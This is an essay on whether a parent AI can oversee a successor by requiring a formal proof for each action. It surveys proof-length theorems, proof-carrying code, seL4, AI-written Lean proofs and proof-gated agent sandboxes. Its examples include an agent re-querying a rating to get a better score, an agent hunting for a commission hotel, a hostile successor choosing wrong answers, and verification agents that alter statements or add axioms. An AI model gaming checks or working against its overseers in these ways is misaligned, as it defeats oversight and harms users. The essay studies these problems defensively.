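A successor may reason in a stronger theory than the checker's, as long as it submits its proofs in T, but translating them into T can make them much longer. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936, which Buss explains in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Let Z₁ be arithmetic with variables for numbers only, let Z₂ add variables for sets of numbers, let Z₃ add variables for sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of Z₁ has a proof of k steps in Z₂ but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in Z₁, and that the same holds for each later theory and the next one up.

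Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on lengths of proofs. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first public proof of the version that counts steps, for arithmetic with the usual addition and multiplication.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that a single new axiom can have the same effect. Let A be a sentence such that T plus the negation of A is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine which sentences that theory proves. Then no computable function f guarantees that every theorem of T with a proof of n symbols in T plus A has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in T. The reason is fairly simple:

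1. Suppose there were such a function f.
2. For any sentence ψ, T plus A has a short proof of "A or ψ", because A is an axiom. Its length n is easy to calculate.
3. T proves "A or ψ" exactly when T plus the negation of A proves ψ.
4. To find out whether T plus the negation of A proves ψ, one could therefore search all texts of up to f(n) symbols for a proof of "A or ψ" in T.
5. This search would be an algorithm for a theory that has none, so f can't exist.

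Let T be PA, and let A be the sentence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA plus the negation of A is consistent if PA is, and no consistent theory that includes PA is decidable. So the result applies to a successor that reasons in PA+1 but has to submit its proofs in PA. For sentences provable in both theories, no computable function of the length of the PA+1 proof bounds the length of the shortest PA proof.

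This doesn't show that anyone will need those sentences. The argument uses sentences of the form "A or ψ", which is an unlikely specification for a valve or a drone.

### Boolos's curious inference

George Boolos (1987), in *A Curious Inference*, gave an example that involves neither self-reference nor provability. It has five premises about a function f and a property D:

- f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
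- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 for every x.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)) for every n and x.
- 1 has D.
- If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The function f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

First-order logic can quantify over all numbers but not over all sets of numbers. The obvious first-order derivation starts from the fact that 1 has D and applies the last premise repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos showed that even the cleverer derivations contain at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential stack of 65,536 twos. A stack of only five twos exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

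In second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets, the proof takes about a page. We call something reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and that contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. By induction, f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5). The set of things that have D contains 1, and it contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, so everything reachable has D, including f(5, 5).

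The example shows how much the choice of T matters. The five premises don't include mathematical induction. If they did, with induction allowed for D, there would be a short first-order proof as well. Set theory also has a short proof of the conclusion, so designers who choose ZFC for the checker avoid the extreme proof length in this case. They can't avoid it in every case, because Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem applies to ZFC too.

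### Trusting only short proofs

A real successor can write only a limited amount, so a parent might not need to trust every proof in T. The parent could approve a successor whose checker rejects any proof longer than, say, a million symbols. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer". If T is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many texts to rule out. Ruling them out one at a time would take a proof whose length is exponential in n.

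Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák each showed that even the shortest version of this proof has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some fixed number greater than 0. Pudlák also showed that for a large class of natural theories the shortest proof is no longer than some polynomial in n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) report in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. If the length were n², for instance, a limit of a million symbols would require a proof of a trillion symbols. The proof in the theory T+1 is much shorter, because T+1 proves once that T is consistent and then only has to fill in the digits of n.

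This helps the parent in the register problem, which reasons in PA and couldn't prove that its successor would never act on a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent can prove this if the successor's checker rejects proofs longer than a million symbols. A proof of 3 × 5 = 12 within that limit, combined with PA's short refutation of it, would give a contradiction only slightly longer than a million symbols, and PA can prove that no contradiction that short exists.

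But the parent may have a limit too. If Con(n) takes more than n symbols to prove, a parent that can handle a million symbols can approve only successors with limits lower than its own. The limits would then fall along the chain, much as the levels from T7 to T0 did. The bounds above don't settle whether this has to happen.

Approving a stronger successor may require much longer proofs. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus the consistency of T is free of short contradictions. Freund and Pakhomov found that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of this kind for PA plus slow consistency, a weakened consistency statement that PA also can't prove. So a polynomial-length proof can sometimes justify a parent in trusting the short proofs of a slightly stronger successor.

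A parent can't avoid these long proofs with one general proof that covers every length limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a claim about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k beyond some point. So a parent can have this general assurance only about claims that T already proves for all large k.

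### Proving a procedure correct once

Designers can avoid many long proofs by letting the checker run a program already proved correct. *Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a tutorial for the proof assistant Coq, illustrates this with a proof that 256 is even. The definition of "even" has two rules: 0 is even, and n + 2 is even whenever n is. The ordinary proof applies the second rule 128 times and writes out n each time as a string of "plus one" symbols, using more than 16,000 of them in all.

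The alternative, called computational reflection, is to write a program that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 or 1, and to prove that any number the program approves is even. The proof for 256 is then just an instruction to run the program on 256. It contains the number twice, so it needs only 512 "plus one" symbols.

Davis and Schwartz (1977) were among the first to work out how a proof checker could gain new inference rules, in a report published in 1979 as *Metamathematical Extensibility for Theorem Verifiers and Proof-Checkers*. Users of their system can add a rule once they have proved, within the system, that the rule's conclusion is a theorem whenever its premises are. The report defines the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that makes the checker accept it, or infinity if no input does. New rules never make an infinite difficulty finite, but a rule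 for algebra can reduce the difficulty of an algebraic identity to 1. Davis and Schwartz conjecture that such rules would greatly reduce the difficulty of large classes of sentences.

Davis and Schwartz prove that these additions are safe, but only by assuming that the system is 1-consistent, which it can't prove about itself. They need this assumption because justifying a rule shows only that a proof of the conclusion exists.

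Artemov calls such rules implicitly verified. They are the rules that lead to the reflection tower. The natural theory for justifying the whole tower contains every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this test", where the test is computable. That theory would therefore prove the consistency of every consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, including ZFC if ZFC is consistent.

Artemov's explicitly verified rules avoid this problem. Each comes with a program that turns proofs of the premises into a proof of the conclusion. T proves that any proof in the extended system can be converted into a proof of the same sentence in T. The conversion works from the axioms towards the conclusion. It leaves the axioms unchanged, handles T's own rules as before, and runs the new rule's program on the proofs built so far wherever that rule appears.

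The program must halt on every input, and an unsound T might prove that it does when it doesn't. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring a programming language in which every program halts, as Coq does. They then don't have to assume that T is sound or even consistent. Suppose T proves that the program's output is a proof of φ. If the output is not a proof of φ, T also proves this by calculation, so T is inconsistent and proves φ anyway.

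Explicitly verified rules work even for Solovay's sentence. A program can search the texts numbered below J(1000) and output either a proof of Φ or the record of its failed search. The program would eventually halt, and PA proves that its output is a proof of Φ in either case. So PA can justify a rule that lets the checker accept Φ immediately. The designers would have to accept a conversion that nobody could ever carry out, but they wouldn't need the soundness schema.

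### Harrison's doubts and later measurements

Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, argues that ordinary step-by-step proofs are less wasteful than supporters of reflection suppose. Davis and Schwartz pointed out that proofs can become enormous in systems without the cut rule, which lets a proof use lemmas. Harrison replies that nobody would base a general theorem prover on such a system. Counting an algebra rule as a single step also ignores the computation needed to apply it.

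Harrison accepted that some theorems have no proof short enough to write, but knew of no example that had come up in ordinary mathematics or verification. Adding reflection wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the extended system would also have theorems whose proofs are too long.

One of Harrison's examples is a logic whose only connective is "if and only if". Stanisław Leśniewski showed that a formula in this logic is provable exactly when every variable occurs an even number of times. Counting the variables looks far easier than writing a proof. A similar but more realistic task is proving that two sums with the same terms in a different order are equal. A program that only compares the terms still has to match them up, which takes roughly n log n steps for n terms if it can sort them. The number of steps in a well-organised proof can grow at the same rate, so the program is faster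 only by a constant factor.

Searching for a proof often takes much longer than writing it out. A theorem prover may examine millions of possibilities, but only the successful path has to appear in the proof. Harrison tested binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing logical formulas and a case that should have favoured reflection. A version that justified every step ran about 40 times slower than a direct program. That slowdown is substantial, but it rarely makes a possible task impossible. Harrison also warned that the fastest programs tend to use features such as arrays and shared data, which make them hard to prove correct.

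Malecha and Bengtson later found larger savings in Coq. In *Extensible and Efficient Automation through Reflective Tactics*, they built the same automated proof methods in Coq's ordinary proof-writing language and in a reflective one. Verifying a small program that added one to each of 26 variables took 151 seconds in the ordinary language and less than 2 seconds with reflection. On a task that moved quantifiers to the front of a formula with 16 "and"s, the reflective version was 42 times as fast as Coq's standard rewriting and 13 times as fast as a newer method. For reordering sums, reflection became faster at about 8 terms.

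Malecha, Chlipala and colleagues (2013), in *MirrorShard*, also found that reflection scaled much better when they verified programs that work directly with computer memory. They add that programs with well-chosen abstractions may produce proof tasks too small to show the advantage clearly.

Faster proof writing also doesn't guarantee faster checking. In Malecha and Bengtson's test with sums, Coq's final check of the reflective proof became quicker than its check of the ordinary proof only on much larger problems. Checking a reflective proof means running the whole search again, including the dead ends that an ordinary proof leaves out. Coq runs these procedures on a built-in virtual machine, and an error in that machine could make the checker accept a false sentence. A checker of a few hundred lines, like the one Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, has no such machine, but the successor then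 has to write out every step.

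## What supplying the proofs has cost in practice

Someone has to find each proof, store or send it, and run a checker on it, and these steps can differ enormously in the resources they need. Computer scientists began measuring those resources in the 1990s, when they attached proofs to programs so that a computer could safely run code from an untrusted source.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee built a system that lets users run their own code inside the kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). The kernel publishes a safety policy, and users send their machine code with a proof that it obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the same arrangement for any host that receives a program from an untrusted source. Both are per-action checking, where each action is running a whole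 program.

In one example, the kernel keeps two words of memory for each user, a tag and some data. The user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. A user submits seven instructions that read the two words, add 1 to the data and write the result back, skipping the write if the tag is zero. The kernel then does the following:

1. It works backwards through the instructions and collects conditions. A read adds the condition that the address is readable, and a write adds the condition that the address is writable. If the program can skip a write, the condition applies only when the write happens.
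2. It joins these conditions into one sentence, which claims that they all hold whenever the program starts in the way the kernel promises to start it.
3. It checks whether the attached text is a proof of that sentence.
4. If it is, the kernel runs the program at full speed without watching it.

The user can't choose which statement to prove, because the kernel derives it from the code. If someone deletes the instruction that skips the write, the kernel derives a stronger statement, that the data word is writable whatever the tag, and the old proof doesn't prove it.

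Even this tiny proof has to account for the size of a register. The program adds 8 to an address and later subtracts 8, and the proof has to show that this gives back the original address. That is obvious for whole numbers, but a register holds only 64 bits, so the proof has to use the fact that the original address fits in one. The checker, about five pages of C, took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

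Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes. They wrote four filters by hand:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check |
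|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs took up about three times as much space as the code. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they admit was a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. Those times exclude cases where the prover got stuck and a programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic. The prover saved these facts, and eventually it handled most practical filters without help.

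The kernel soon made up the time it spent checking proofs. The usual alternative was an interpreter that checked every step of the filter as it ran, which made filters about ten times slower. Compared with the interpreter, proof checking saved time overall on the TCP filter after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee measured. Compared with the fastest alternative, which inserted safety checks into the machine code, it saved time after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute of traffic.

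These proofs were easy because the filters had no loops and at most 47 instructions, and the policy concerned only which memory they touched and whether they finished. A filter that accepted the wrong packets could still have passed. For programs with loops, someone also has to supply an invariant for each loop. Necula and Lee still regarded finding proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. They mention that adding run-time checks to a program can make this easier by leaving less to prove. They never needed to add any, but a successor that couldn't find a proof for one action might similarly offer a slower or more cautious action whose proof is easier.

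### Larger proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel, and its developers wanted to prove much more than memory safety. According to the paper *seL4*, their proof connects an abstract specification of what the kernel should do with the C code that does it. The research group Trustworthy Systems gives the size of the original kernel as 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. People wrote it by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle. Printed out, it would make a stack of paper half a metre high.

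The project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation, programming and much new research. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Even counting just those 12 person-years, each person verified only about 625 lines of C a year on average.

The ratio of 27 to 1 depends heavily on the tools, so it is an unreliable guide to the effort other projects would need. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) criticises a published table in which newer projects appear to need a third or a quarter as many lines of proof per line of code as seL4 did. The table mixes systems whose proofs people wrote step by step with systems proved using automatic solvers. Much of a solver's reasoning never appears in the proof script, so a short script may still require a lot of computation.

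A verified program also needs new proofs whenever it changes. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports that the proofs total 1.3 million lines. They now cover further properties, such as confidentiality and the correctness of the compiled code. The developers accept no change to the code until the proofs pass again. A machine that rewrites itself under per-action checking would likewise need new proofs each time it changed, at least for the parts of its code that the specification covers.

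Proofs by exhaustive search can be much larger than seL4's. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the whole numbers can't be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. A cluster with 800 processor cores took about two days to produce the proof, which was almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes. It takes less storage, but checking it takes more computing because the checker must first reconstruct the full proof.

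*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) gives separate figures for each stage of a second run of the same problem. The search took 508 days of processor time and produced a 175-terabyte record. Converting the record into a more detailed format took another 871 days and increased it to 389 terabytes. Checking it with a formally verified program took 2,608 days, about five times as long as the search. On an 800-core cluster, that check alone would take more than three days.

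Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. In arguing for weak checkers, Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a prover tries many possibilities and writes down only the path that worked. But researchers split the problem about Pythagorean triples into a million cases, and the proof had to rule out all of them, so it had to record most of the search. The detailed format and the verified checker made checking slower still. However, the checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory, because it didn't have to hold the whole proof at once. A small, trusted machine could have done the check, given enough time and storage for the proof.

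Specifications that forbid something in a very large number of situations could lead to proofs like this one. A successor would then have good reason to look for an argument that covers many of them at once, as an invariant does.

### How far AI has reduced the cost of finding proofs

Until recently, people wrote most large formal proofs by hand, which was slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook takes about a week. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

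In September 2025, an AI system from the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. Hales considers automatic formalisation a practical reality in 2026. In March, Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, 26 times as many as the Kepler proof and more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

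Line counts are a somewhat inflated measure of the achievement, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Pruning later cut the sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But no amount of pruning would much change the comparison between 11 days and 20 work-years.

How much effort this saves depends on what one counts. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean version that took 17 hours to produce. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a textbook page. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours, so the post concludes that the effort required has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

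That comparison is between hours of human labour and hours of elapsed time, during which a great many processors may have been running. A reader of the post estimates, without giving a source, that the computing cost one or two million dollars, which would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If the estimate is about right, AI made the proof thousands of times faster but only about ten times cheaper. Speed may matter most when a parent is waiting to approve an action, but the price will still matter to anyone paying for thousands of such proofs.

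Most proofs cost far less than that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model solved ten open research problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The $2,000 doesn't include formalising each argument in Lean, which the model did afterwards. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that has sometimes turned an open problem stated in ordinary language into a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model formally verify their own papers without a company's resources.

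The resources needed for checking have not fallen in the same way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that when Anthropic asked the post's author to look at the Fermat proof, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author told Anthropic that nobody could expect a verdict until the code compiled, which happened only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker worked, but it needed much more than the modest computer people tend to imagine when they think of a weak system supervising a strong one.

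Part of the trouble is that a Lean file usually contains instructions for building a proof, which the computer has to carry out before Lean's small kernel can check the result. A successor could carry out the instructions itself and send the finished proof, which would leave the parent with less to compute but more to store.

### From theorems to software

Most actions that a successor might propose involve programs, payments or machines, and their proofs tend to be long and dull rather than deep like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* predicts that this work will be easier than research mathematics. It gives the examples of proving that a set of security rules is consistent and that an automated contract can't cost its owner more than a fixed amount. A reader replies that most of the effort will then go into deciding what the software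 should do, since a proof only shows that the software meets its written specification.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tests coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, on the software-verification problems in VeriSoftBench-Aristotle. Much of the work went into making sure that successes were real. Lean's approval shows that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the agent left the intended statement unchanged, that it worked without looking at a reference solution, or that reviewers later examined the same file. The experiment therefore has each agent write its proof in an isolated workspace, has a fresh reviewer check it, and ties the decision to one particular file. It also checks for extra axioms, because an agent that is allowed to add axioms can prove anything.

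Leaked solutions and technical faults can therefore distort the success rates of AI provers in either direction. A leaked solution matters less under per-action checking, because the parent wants to know whether the action meets the specification, and a copied proof establishes that as well as an original one. A proof of an altered statement would also fail the check, because the system itself writes the sentence φ and passes it to the checker. But a high benchmark score that depends on leaked solutions would be a poor guide to how often a successor will find proofs for new actions.

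### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours' use of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Human referees often need months for one paper, so mathematicians could not read the collection as fast as the model had written it. Readers had no record of the model's reliability, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

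About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena. Readers of these can trust a proof checker instead of the author, much as a parent AI that checks a proof for each action doesn't have to trust its successor.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three came with Lean code.

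A person can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a checker would catch it. Still, the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three withdrawals trace back to a single error, and since more than half the manuscripts had no code, an error placed at random would probably have fallen in one of those. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

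Lean code attached to a paper may also prove less than the paper claims. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the post's author suspects that it published before finishing all the formal versions.

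Somebody also has to run the checks. When the Xena post appeared, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers and tested the code. The post's author expected the results to pass. The model had produced its manuscripts and proofs faster than people could organise the checking, even though most of the checking is mechanical.

### Agents that must prove each action

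AI agents already send documents, make bookings and spend money, and several groups have proposed requiring them to supply a proof first. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to every call an agent makes to an outside tool. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents and gives the agent no other way to act. Before each call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. It bases this on a formal contract, a model of what each tool can do, and the information the agent can see. It makes the call only if the agent supplies a valid Lean proof. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

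In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract requires three things at every moment:

- The bookings, including fees, come to at most €2,000.
- Nobody but the consulate receives the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an AI model and a prompt that both sides have agreed on. The agency also receives €300 from a protected deposit once the trip is booked and the visa is granted.

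The travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to prove is false and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and asks again to try to get a better one, but the recorded rating stays at 5. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for €900. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address, the Airlock blocks that call too. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

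The proofs in this session are very short. For the €900 booking, the agent must show that, whatever the booking service returns, the total stays within €2,000 and the hotel's rating is high enough. A standard Lean command can run through the possible responses and do the arithmetic. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to keep most proofs this easy by building contracts from reusable modules. For example, someone might prove once that a payment tool never charges more than the amount requested, and every later proof about a budget could use that fact.

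Requiring proofs mainly reduces work for the people who write the rules. Some existing safeguards, such as CaMeL and FORGE, let a call run if it satisfies a rule written in advance. To be sure the rule is safe, its author has to think through every situation in which it might allow a harmful action. It is easy to write that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would cause one. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, the author writes only the condition that must hold and the models of the tools. The agent then has to prove that its particular action preserves the condition in the current situation. Each proof is easier than a proof about the whole rule, but the agent needs a new one for every call.

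Searching for a proof also takes time, and the system's state may change during the search. The Airlock keeps working between calls, for example by ending the contract and refunding the deposit when a deadline passes, so a proof has to cover every state the system could reach before the call runs. If the agent expects a long search, it can aim for a proof that stays valid for longer, but that proof must cover more possible changes and may be harder to find. A slow prover can therefore face a harder task than a fast one, which doesn't happen in mathematics.

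*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar system for finance. Aristotle, an AI model from the company Harmonic, translates a bank's policies and regulations into Lean, and an agent's action goes ahead only if Lean proves that it complies with them. Rashie says the check delays an action by microseconds. That seems plausible for a simple rule, such as a limit on order size, since Necula and Lee's fastest check took 780 microseconds on a 1990s processor. But the figure can hardly include translating the policies, which happens beforehand, and an action that needed a real search for a proof would take much longer.

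Ciliberto and colleagues have proved in Lean that their design enforces a contract against any agent, even a malicious one, under stated assumptions about the Airlock and the tools. They leave open how well agents would work under it. They call for measuring how long agents take to find proofs, how long the Airlock takes to check them, and how many requests expire in the meantime. They also want researchers to report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, because a system that refused every request would never break a contract.

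## Good actions refused for want of a proof

A system that refused everything would never do better than its fallback. Per-action checking can refuse a good action for any of three reasons:

- The action meets the specification, but T has no proof that it does.
- T has a proof, but the successor doesn't find it before the moment to act has passed.
- The case for the action depends on facts that nobody has formalised, such as how tyres grip a wet road.

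Missing axioms, slow searches and missing facts need different remedies, so it matters which of them causes most of the refusals.

### A program that PA cannot approve

Goodstein sequences give a clear example of a missing axiom. To form one, write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

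Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove this, although PA can prove it for each starting number separately.

Suppose a program takes a number from an operator, closes a valve, follows the Goodstein sequence from that number and reopens the valve at 0. The program meets its specification, which is that the valve always reopens, but a checker for PA must refuse it because PA has no proof of this. As with the hydra game, the same checker could still accept a request to run the program on any one number.

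No engineer would want this valve, because if an operator entered 4, it would stay shut for longer than the operator's lifetime. A realistic specification would require the valve to reopen within ten minutes, which would be easy to prove if it had a timer. When there is a deadline, a finite calculation can settle whether a fully described program meets it, and PA can in principle carry out that calculation. Missing axioms are therefore unlikely to cause many refusals in ordinary engineering, though the proofs may still be too long to find.

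### When acting without a proof would pay

In the register problem, a right answer earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 1,000, and the fallback scores 0. Suppose the successor offers an answer without a proof, and the parent gives it a probability p of being right. On average, acting on it earns

20p − 1,000(1 − p)

This is more than 0 when p is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 points, and at 99.9% it is worth almost 19. Per-action checking scores 0 in both cases. The rule therefore forfeits the actions between 98% confidence and certainty. Below 98% it loses no points, because a parent maximizing expected points would also refuse.

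The range of forfeited actions shrinks as mistakes become more serious. If a wrong answer lost a million points, acting without a proof would be worthwhile only above 99.998% confidence. The range grows when the fallback itself does harm, as braking hard on a motorway might. If the fallback scores −10, the parent should act whenever its confidence is above about 97%.

These figures assume that the successor isn't working against the parent. Suppose the parent is considering 1,000 possible answers, 990 right and 10 wrong, and can't tell them apart. An answer picked at random is right with probability 99%, so the parent can expect to gain by acting on it. But a hostile successor that knows which answers are wrong can offer a wrong one every time, and the parent loses 1,000 points. Requiring a proof protects the parent from this kind of selection, which is a good reason to accept some lost points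 when the successor may be hostile.

### Do undecidability results doom the method?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Some researchers draw pessimistic conclusions from results like this. Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that strict containment would require simulating such a program, which is infeasible both in theory and in practice.

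No algorithm can recognise every harmful program. For any harmless program P, we can write a second program that runs P and then floods a building if P finishes. The second program does harm exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that recognised every harmful program could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

This rules out a test that gives the right answer about every program. A proof checker doesn't need to be such a test, because it is allowed to refuse harmless programs. If P never finishes but T can't prove it, the checker refuses the second program, and the designers can ask for a program with no instruction to flood anything.

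Many practical tests refuse some good programs in this way. Suppose a test for the 100-litre tank records only whether the level is between 0 and 50 litres, between 51 and 90, or between 91 and 100. The test treats a move from one range to another as possible if any level in the first range could lead to any level in the second. It can approve a program that adds 10 litres whenever the level is 90 or less, because no range then leads to an overflow. But it refuses a program that adds 20 litres only when the level is exactly 75. That program is safe, but the test records only that the level is between 51 and 90, and adding 20 litres at 90 would overflow the tank. The successor can get approval by asking for a test with narrower ranges or choosing a program that is easier to analyse.

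The reply works best when designers or successors can choose what to build with a proof in mind. It helps much less with a large neural network that is already trained, because its developers didn't arrange its millions of numbers to make proofs easy. The impossibility results also don't show how many useful programs have proofs that someone could find, so that question needs other evidence.

### Self-improvement with and without proof

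Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the strictest requirement, because it must prove that each rewrite is better than continuing to run its current code. The value of continuing includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). To compare the two, the machine needs axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and how its environment behaves.

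Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, even with unlimited computing power. A realistic machine also misses improvements whose proofs take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber argues that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". But programmers improve software every day by testing changes, usually without proving anything.

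Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so their system tests changes empirically instead. Their example is giving a coding agent an extra tool for running tests. The tool may help an agent built on one language model and confuse an agent built on another, and nobody has axioms that would settle which will happen.

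Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
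4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in real software projects. A separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models never changed, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

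The archive mattered as well as the tests. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have excluded both. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent also did worse.

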